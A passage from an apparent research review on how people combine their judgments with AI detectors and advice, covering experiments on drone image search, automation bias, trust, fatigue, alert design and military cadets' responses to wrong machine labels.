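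Their estimates of how people actually behave come from ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered a question alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 such pairs of answers, from 315 workers, and left out cases where the AI had not committed to an answer. Workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI help, but those using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, lower than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone.

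These data are much clearer evidence of too little trust than of double counting. Workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds 86%, and estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The analysis ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but it couldn't establish how far they allowed for it. The model's prediction that a stronger AI can reduce accuracy was therefore not observed in this experiment.

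Drone images may well involve more overlap than exam questions, since the reviewer and the detector look at the same pixels. Evidence from radiology points that way. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

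### What experiments on combinations have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed every difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

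People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer of flagged images does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Both patterns appeared in one of the experiments, which used equally accurate AIs for two tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

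A person can also add less to a machine that is already accurate. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to pick out faulty products with advice from an alarm system. They designed the task so that students alone would be right about 80% of the time, and one version of the alarm was right 90% of the time. By signal detection theory, a student would have been right about 92% of the time with that alarm if they weighed its advice perfectly and their errors were independent of its errors. That is a gain of two percentage points over the alarm alone, and any misjudged disagreement with the alarm would reduce it. The students relied on this alarm too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their reliance and improved their performance.

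Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) also examined feedback in a reply to the meta-analysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Compared with the better of the person and the AI working alone, the two together scored 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference is tentative, because the interval around it just includes zero. The evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its answers, with scores of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But none of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them could be responsible. A search team would struggle to provide such feedback, because it seldom finds out what it missed.

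Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across very different experiments.

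Both meta-analyses compare the combination with the person or the machine alone, whichever turned out to be better. This is a demanding standard, because a search team in a new valley doesn't know in advance which that will be. A comparison of accuracy also leaves out time. In the 6,000-image example, the person and the detector together find fewer targets than either does alone, but the team may reasonably prefer to use both because that takes one hour rather than 50.

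Combinations of a person and a machine do better when a fixed rule merges their readings. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, modelled how to do this for image classification, allowing for the different ways people and machines express confidence. Berger and colleagues consider the gains from such statistical combination well documented.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a rule for combining human and AI verdicts on 1,918 AI-written sentences that needed fact-checking. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had not seen that verdict. People were less accurate than the AI overall, at 80.6% against 87.7%. But their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, to 71.3% against 60.5%,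 so the rule raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. A drone team could apply the same idea by having people review the images that score just below the detector's threshold, if its scores are a good guide to where it fails.

### What the calculations leave out

The 6,000-image example assumes that the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each image and that error rates stay constant. At ten seconds each, the reviewer could view every image in about 17 hours, but would probably find fewer than 90% of the targets. The new detection rate can't be calculated from the theory, so someone would have to measure it with reviewers working at that speed.

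Kong and colleagues and Campagner and colleagues both measure accuracy, which counts every error equally. When the target is rare, a useless program can therefore score higher than a useful one. In the version of the example with independent errors, the detector and reviewer together make about seven errors in 6,000 images: six false reports and one miss. A program that never reported anyone would make only six errors.

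Signal detection theory can account for some errors being worse than others. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on the base rate and the value of each outcome. In a search, this means reporting an image when its likelihood ratio is greater than the odds against a target multiplied by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If the odds are 999 to 1 against and the two errors are equally bad, the ratio must be above 999, and even an image that both the detector and the reviewer had marked would fall short at 810. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio of 10 is enough. The formula can't determine how bad each error is. An unnecessary look at an image takes 30 seconds and a wasted climb may take a ground team half a day, so the detector should have a much lower threshold than the person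 who sends out the team. The threshold should be far higher where a false alarm could lead to a strike on a civilian.

People also know things that are not in the footage. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did improve when they received contextual information that the AI did not have. A searcher may know where the missing hiker's phone last connected to the network. If that makes a particular gully ten times as likely as the rest of the valley, the odds that any image of the gully shows the hiker should be about ten times higher before anyone looks at it. The calculations above leave out such knowledge, so they understate what a well-informed person can contribute.

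Outside knowledge can cause double counting. An analyst who has heard a report of armed men in the area has good reason to start with higher odds that people in the video are armed. But the report may also lead the analyst to see a blurred line as a rifle, and then to record the rifle as confirmation of the report.

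## Experiments on AI help in watching and searching, and on ways to present it

Real reviewers find large targets more easily than small ones, get worse as they tire, and search differently when a machine is searching too. The 6,000-image example left out these effects by giving the reviewer a constant 90% detection rate. Experimenters have measured all of them, mostly with students and paid online workers rather than professional footage reviewers.

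### Searching without help

One team of researchers had 417 online workers search a set of 500 satellite images to find out how well people search aerial images on their own. Each worker saw a sample picture of an object, such as a plane, a ship or a swimming pool, and then marked everything of the same type in a larger image, typically in about eight seconds. The workers found 68% of the targets, and 34% of their marks were wrong. When the researchers repeated the test with 249 people and 200 of the images, people found 72% of the targets, and 27% of their marks were wrong.

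The workers detected larger targets much more often. The researchers' statistical model predicted a detection rate above 90% for objects of about 100 by 100 pixels or more, but below 80% for an object of the median size, 66 by 66 pixels. A person photographed from search height may be only a few dozen pixels long, in the range where the workers did worst.

False marks were most common in images with a single target, where 57% of the marks were wrong, perhaps because people expected more targets than there were. Every image contained at least one target, so the test can't show how many false marks people would make in images with none.

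In the second experiment, people were more likely to find an object if its colour matched the sample. But colour did not significantly affect how difficult they said an image was, so they may not have noticed how much it was guiding them. A squinter looking for a red jacket could therefore miss a hiker who has taken it off, without feeling that the search has become harder.

These results are a rough benchmark for untrained people. The researchers provided no zoom tool and didn't clearly define what counted as the same type of object, so some errors were disagreements about whether, say, a van matches a saloon car. A trained image analyst with a large monitor may well do better.

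### Two hours of monitoring

In another experiment, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of their two main tasks, they checked photographs for enemy tanks, which differed slightly from friendly ones in their proportions and gun barrels. Software marked the tanks it classed as enemy and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. In the easier task, students counted green diamonds on a map, again with a suggested answer. The software was right 86.7% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

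Students with the better software were more accurate at both tasks. Among those with the worse software, accuracy at checking tanks stayed about the same for the first 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour to a low about two standard deviations below where it had started. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes, which suggests that motivation was part of the problem. The better software made the decline smaller and shorter. Accuracy at counting diamonds fell less.

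Tired students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations on the tank task, although one theory of fatigue predicted that they would accept more to save effort. Compared with how often the software was right, the students accepted too many recommendations at the start of the session and too few by the end, a shift from something like automation bias towards algorithm aversion. The researchers suggested that weighing up the software's advice is an extra task, which tired people drop.

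The experiment had no group without software, so it can't show whether advice that is right 60% of the time is better than none. Earlier research had put the break-even point at about 70%. The students also had to check an image about once a minute, which is far busier than watching an empty road at night. The researchers scored only the percentage of correct decisions, so their results can't distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a change of threshold.

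### Aids that miss and aids that raise false alarms

An aid can give a false alert or stay silent when it should give one, and people adapt to each error differently. Researchers call acting on an alert *compliance*, and taking no action when the aid is silent *reliance*. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance to errors of omission.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. People complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. Both responses make sense, because an aid that seldom gives an alert is usually right when it does, and one that gives alerts readily seldom misses anything.

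Both kinds of aid reduced trust by a similar amount, but Jackson and colleagues had made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Misses are much harder to notice in a real search, so trust in a detector that misses people may stay too high. This is an inference, because the experiment used collision warnings rather than footage.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of 22 articles about people who used an imperfect alarm system while doing a second task. When the system's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was ten percentage points higher, people acted on an alarm without checking it about seven points more often. When the system's silence was ten points more likely to be correct, they accepted it unchecked about nine points more often. They also checked a more accurate system less, but the figures on checking come from only three articles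 on alarms and two on silence.

People therefore adjust in the right direction, at least when they can find out how accurate the aid is. In Schuler's own experiments, participants learned this from feedback after every trial, and those told in advance how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster. Participants also gave up some accuracy at spotting threats to do better at a second task, steering a marker on another display. A search team seldom finds out what it missed, so it can learn to discount false alarms much more easily than it can learn to distrust an unmarked image.

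This complicates the advice to lower a detector's threshold so that it finds more people. In the 6,000-image example, a lower threshold would reduce precision from about 4% to 1%. The calculation assumed that the reviewer would look at every flag as carefully as before, but the research on compliance suggests that the reviewer would become quicker to dismiss flags.

### Experienced operators and a target alert

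Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified US Army drone operators with an average of more than six years' experience. Each spent an hour in an Army simulator searching for an important target in a busy civilian area. A new identification system also gave them the map positions of suspected armoured vehicles, which they had to confirm or reject. For 11 operators, 10% of the system's alerts were false; for the other 11, 30% were.

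Two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust between the groups. On one other question, operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when unsure. The researchers had designed the experiment to produce a clear difference in trust for use in later studies, and concluded that the design needed changing. The pandemic stopped recruitment before they reached the planned 34 operators, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

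The difference in trust seemed to be greatest among the most tired operators, most of whom had come to the laboratory after working more than 12 hours that day. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so this result is only a lead for further research. The experiment shows that experienced operators may barely notice a large difference in false alarms over an hour. Wilson and colleagues did not report how many vehicles the operators identified correctly, so it is unclear whether the difference in false alarms affects operators' decisions.

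### When two views disagree

Sometimes the footage is accurate but out of date. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) had 33 people supervise a simulated ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. At certain points the vehicle stopped, and the participant chose whether to let it continue by itself or take control. At about half of these stops, the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs blocking the way, while the vehicle's own camera showed a clear path.

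Participants were more likely to take control when the views conflicted, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. The path was clear in those cases, so the older picture caused unnecessary interventions. Intervening took little effort, though, because the scenario ended when they pressed the button and nobody had to drive. Participants still said they valued the drone's view, mainly for the overview and sense of safety it gave them.

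This experiment tested how people handle conflicting pictures. No AI interpreted the video, so it did not test how people respond to a wrong machine reading. The experiment does show that a second source of information can change a decision without prompting much extra thought, even when that source is often out of date. A drone log entry such as "road blocked" could have the same effect on a driver who arrives an hour later.

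### Looking first, then seeing the machine's answer

A common proposal for preventing automation bias is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice. An experiment with simulated drone video varied when the advice appeared, which provides some indirect evidence on this proposal.

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 17 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a dim landscape from a drone flying at 25 metres. Participants had two and a half seconds to classify each object as a target or not, and a coloured marker showed the AI's answer. In some blocks the answer appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared roughly one to one and a half seconds later and was right 90% of the time. The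 experimenters had told everyone that the AI was not perfect.

| Marker | People's accuracy when it was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, 78% reliable | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Delayed, 90% reliable | 90.3% | 61.1% |

The marker's wrong answers did less harm when they came late. Because the late marker was also more reliable, the experiment can't isolate the effect of timing. But people usually follow a more reliable aid more, so reliability doesn't easily explain why they followed the late marker less when it was wrong. A simpler explanation is that some people had already pressed the button before the marker appeared. The paper is also inconsistent about whether all the blocks were dim or only half.

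If the marker was wrong as often as the experimenters intended, overall accuracy works out to about 79% with the instant marker and 87% with the delayed one. The markers alone would have scored 78% and 90%. People using the instant marker therefore did barely better than the marker alone, and people using the delayed one did slightly worse, even though the delay helped them resist the marker's errors.

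Judging first may also lead people to rely too little on the AI. The ChatBench workers answered each question alone before they saw the AI's response, and they gave its evidence far too little weight. No comparison group saw the AI's response first, so it isn't clear whether the order was responsible.

If a search team shows its reviewer only flagged images, the reviewer knows that the detector has found something in each one, even if the software hides the boxes. Mixing in some unflagged images would make the reviewer's first judgement more independent, but the reviewer would have more images to view.

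### Adding more reviewers

Having a second person check the same image is another safeguard. It works best if the two people make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones if both see the same machine reading. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), people did a similar virtual-reality drone task, and the researchers combined their separate answers into simulated groups. A majority vote of eight people was right 99.0% of the time when the AI's marker was right, but only 42.6% of the time when the marker was wrong, slightly below the individual average of 43.5%.

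Participants' confidence was not much of a safeguard either. When the marker was wrong, even people who said they were very highly confident were right only about 58% of the time. The researchers also trained software to classify objects from the participants' brain activity, and for groups of eight the software was right 68.3% of the time despite the wrong marker. However, this method requires electrode caps, which few search teams will want to wear.

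When the researchers in the 2026 experiment weighted answers by speed, groups of eight scored 74% if a wrong marker appeared instantly and 100% if it appeared after a delay. Group members never met or discussed an image, so the results apply to independent reviews, not to discussions between analysts. These findings suggest that a second reviewer should examine the footage before seeing the machine's reading or the first reviewer's. Asking several people whether they agree with the same red box is a much weaker check.

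### Showing two possible answers

Software could also show its two most likely answers instead of one. For example, a detector that would normally label a long object "rifle" might offer "rifle" and "tripod". Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this kind of display on questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. None of the tasks involved drone video. More than 420 people took part online, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

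The researchers used the display only for questions on which the AI had been least confident. It showed the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and the person then chose an answer. On the 122 questions in the final test, the display raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

Nearly all the benefit came when the AI's answer was right. In those cases, the display raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. The figures show that the display did not reliably help people correct the AI, but they don't show that wrong suggestions made people less accurate overall.

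In their individual answers, people in the experiment tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. So if "rifle" always appears above "tripod", adding "tripod" may do little. Software could vary the order, but the experiment did not test whether that helps.

### Evidence, explanations, verdicts and confidence scores

Jain and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of displays in their fact-checking research, which also used a rule to combine human and AI verdicts on AI-written sentences. They ran ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work: its search results, quotations it had chosen as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The table gives results for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest. Its verdicts on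 these were right about 60% of the time.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict only | Significantly better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
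| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Only search results with quoted evidence did, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a further round, the researchers combined several people's answers to the least certain sentences and used the AI's verdict for the rest. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3% when people saw the evidence and 89.3% when they worked without help.

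In this experiment, presenting an explanation with a verdict seems to have made the machine's mistakes more persuasive, although explanations are often recommended to help people catch such mistakes. The display warned people that the information could be misleading, but that was not enough to prevent the harm. The warnings may still have helped, since the experiment had no version without them for comparison.

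In a later round, the average accuracy of people from the same pool working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the least certain sentences, and a full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help. A display that works for newly recruited volunteers may therefore need testing again once they have some experience.

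The nearest equivalent to a quotation for a video-language model would be a link to the relevant clip. A reviewer who reads that a bag changed hands could then watch a ten-second clip instead of searching the whole recording. But a video model can point to the wrong moment, as the surveillance search system in *ForeSea* often did, whereas the quotations in the fact-checking experiment were guaranteed to come word for word from the web page. Even a correct link would not help the reviewer find an event that the model left out.

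The way a probability is presented also affects how well people reason with it. Schuler describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) in which 48 doctors had to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They were right in 10% of cases when given the information as probabilities, but 46% when given it as counts of people. A drone team could likewise tell its reviewers that about five of the 125 flags are likely to be real, rather than quoting the detector's detection and false alarm rates. Schuler notes that researchers have done little to test this format on people doing two tasks at once.

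### Dividing the work

An AI can hand people the cases it is likely to get wrong, instead of showing them its answers. This worked in the fact-checking experiment, where the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well. It worked much less well across the wider range of tasks that Xu and colleagues tested. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time, and the best rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the vote raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

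The possible gain was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the tasks about detecting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The study was too small to establish whether a gain of 0.4 points was real, and people with expert knowledge might have contributed more.

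The researchers also had the AI divide each question into parts, about nine on average. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, passed about a fifth of all the parts to people, and then combined the answers. On the questions where the AI had been least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 points for questions about long texts and by 10 points for factual questions that required searching the web. It made no difference on deception and lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on difficult science questions. Each source supplied only about 15 test questions on average, so the exact figures mean little.

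The failure on deception is more informative. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model broke the gardening advice into parts and included no question about the suspicious behaviour. A system for analysing video could easily fail in a similar way. It might have its reviewer confirm the colour of a car, the number of people beside it and the time they arrived, then conclude that a handover took place. The reviewer would have answered every part correctly without judging whether there was a handover.

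### Saying less in an alert

An alert takes time to hear or read, and the person may miss something else in the meantime. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested shorter alerts with 114 people who monitored four simulated delivery drones. The display showed 24 changing values, such as battery charge and altitude, and three or four became critical within about 17 seconds. Before each scene, participants received a briefing on either most or only a few of the problems to come.

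One voice assistant described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other used the briefing to shorten its alerts. If the person already expected drone 3 to run low on power, it would say "battery low" without naming the drone, and use the time saved to announce another problem. People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the second assistant, they also detected more problems, did so sooner and reported no greater mental demand.

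People whose briefing had covered only a few problems benefited most, whereas earlier computer simulations had predicted the largest benefit for those who knew most in advance. The assistant had more to tell the people who had been briefed on less, and being brief gave it time to do so.

Short alerts were safer in the experiment than they would be in a search, because every alert was true and the assistant had an exact record of what each person had been told. With drone video, a tired reviewer might assume that a short alert such as "person again" meant the searcher they had just dismissed. The full alert, with a location and a picture, would take longer but make a mistaken assumption easier to notice.

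### Recommendations without a measured effect

Several proposals follow reasonably from these experiments but were not tested in them. Andersson and Othman drew up 15 design guidelines, including one for an indicator of how old the drone's picture is compared with the ground vehicle's. They designed a display with this indicator but did not measure whether it would prevent unnecessary interventions. When the vehicle asked for a decision, all their participants saw a still from the drone's earlier pass, so the experiment can't show whether the still helped.

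The researchers who ran the two-hour drone simulation suggested two measures for long shifts, making the software's recommendations more noticeable and monitoring operators for stress and fatigue. More noticeable recommendations might stop tired people from ignoring good advice, but they could easily do harm when the software is right only 60% of the time. Wilson and colleagues recommended aids that reduce tired operators' work without giving them much more to check. This aim is sensible but hard to achieve when the main safeguard is that the operator checks everything.

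The fact-checking results are a good reason to try linking written summaries to the source clips, but those participants were reading sentences, not checking a model's account of a video. A direct test would give reviewers the same AI-written log of drone footage with and without links. The log would include some invented events and omit some real ones, and researchers would count how many of each the reviewers found.

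## Experiments on whether people follow a wrong machine reading

In an experiment with simulated drone strikes, people gave up their own answer more than half the time when a robot contradicted it at random. In another, wrong labels on filmed scenes had no measurable effect on whether military cadets opened fire. Experiments on identifying aircraft and judging faces gave results in between. The results probably differ because of what participants could check for themselves, how sure they were and how the researchers measured the machine's influence.

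### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students to play the operator of an armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, the student saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a wavy line, meaning civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its answer, and the student answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

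The robot could not process images, and it disagreed with half of the students' answers regardless of whether they were right. When it disagreed, students changed their identification 58.3% of the time. In 61.9% of cases, their decision about the missile was the opposite of the one their first answer implied. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

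There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed with a student, it was right only if the student had been wrong, which was about 28% of the time. Students would therefore have kept an accuracy of about 72% in these trials if they had ignored the robot. They still used some judgment, since they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They were also less likely to change their answer when the robot labeled people they had judged to be civilians as enemies. When the robot agreed with them, they nearly always kept their answers, so they lost about nine percentage points of accuracy over all 12 trials, compared with 18 in the trials where it disagreed.

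The second experiment tested 423 adults online and had similar results. Participants changed 67.3% of the answers that the robot contradicted, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They changed 67.9% of these answers when the robot was an animated humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% even when it was a machine that gave its answers in a text box.

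The robot's agreement also gave people unwarranted confidence, which accuracy scores don't measure. When it agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. But the robot agreed with right and wrong answers equally often, so its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right.

This experiment was less like video analysis than its drone setting suggests. It tested memory of briefly shown symbols, and when the picture reappeared, nothing in it could reveal the answer. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model how the military identifies targets.

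The participants' reversals are also hard to call unreasonable. The robot told them that it was fallible but was programmed to process this kind of image, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Someone who believes the robot is better at the task has a good reason to switch to its answer. The participants' mistake was to believe this without any evidence of the robot's accuracy.

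### Cadets and the public identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. They could check it against the picture and change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

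Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, compared with 58% in the robot experiment, but the 23% includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts people about half the time. If nearly all the changes came in those rounds, people changed their answer about 46% of the time when the advice contradicted them, which is closer to the 58% in the robot experiment.

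These participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right. Those who got every practice round right later changed 18% of their answers after receiving AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI. But half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

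Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Their main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the earlier participants in 9.0%. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds, and the earlier participants in 45.1%. The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

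The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people. They appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, because the totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are about what the design would produce for right and wrong advice together. About half of those rounds would have had right advice, which could not mislead anyone. The researchers' statistical model used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores. It estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The raw counts give almost the same rates, with cadets following wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds (8%) and the public in 143 of about 796 (18%).

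The figure of about 45% for rejecting right advice has a more serious problem. If only half the rounds had right advice, people kept their first answer in about 90% of those rounds. Many of those first answers must already have been right, so there was no conflicting advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds is too large for that. Their results therefore don't establish how often either group rejected right advice, or that this was more common than accepting wrong advice.

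The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing, but it can't be attributed to military training. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the cadets had much more opportunity to use chatbots and see them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. This is true of recognising a wing tip, but less obviously of deciding whether to believe an AI. Because the two groups took part in different years, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from that of being a cadet.

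The groups also differed in nationality and skill. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. A difference remained in the model after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the source of the advice had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The "tested" sources were no more accurate than the others, but the cadets' approach would be the better one if the descriptions were honest.

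### Resisting wrong advice and refusing right advice

Other experiments also suggest that expertise helps people resist wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors followed an AI's wrong suggestions less than online participants did in most versions of a task about teaching. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning.

People can resist wrong advice simply by ignoring all advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts doing an art task with professionals doing a dermatology task. Misleading AI advice lowered the non-experts' accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%, and the professionals' from 51.0% to 43.9%. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the professionals kept their answer 85% of the time and the non-experts 67%. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right,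 the professionals adopted the AI's answer 10% of the time and the non-experts 31%.

The tasks differed as well as the people, so expertise may not fully explain the results. Within the art task, however, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. A search team whose reviewers never accept a false flag would also need to check how many true flags they dismiss before concluding that they review well.

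The same people can seem good or bad at judging an AI's advice, depending on the denominator. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice had been right in about two-thirds of those cases, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. But the AI was right roughly three-quarters of the time, so there was much more right advice to override. With the simplest display, people overrode 32% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong advice. They had a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong, but not enough for their overrides to help overall.

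*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also uses different denominators for the two errors. Teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from right advice. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The second figure rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. A drone team that adds a second AI to check the first could have the same problem, especially if both AIs misread the same shadow.

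It also matters whether people would have been right without the AI. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues with two possible answers, people adopted wrong suggestions more than half the time, but most would have got those questions wrong anyway.

To measure automation bias in video review, a team needs to record each reviewer's answer before showing the machine's. It can then calculate how often reviewers give up a right answer for a wrong machine reading, and how often they give up a wrong answer for a right one. A low first rate is a good result only if the second rate is high, because reviewers who ignore the machine would have low rates for both.

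### Labels on filmed scenes

The Australian Army study by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues came closest to the work of a drone operator or video analyst. In 2024, 54 Australian military cadets each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, playing the gunner of a remote weapon that protected colleagues on the ground. In some clips, a person came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In others, a man or woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and the labels were styled like those of a commercial vision system. The cadets were told to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent, and the researchers counted shooting as correct if the person was armed.

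Labels had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they made it darker and blurrier and tested another 27 cadets. The labels still had no significant effect.

| Label | Right decisions, clear footage | Right decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

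The paper presents these figures as results for the cabin clips alone, but they average to its totals for all the clips, so they almost certainly cover both sets.

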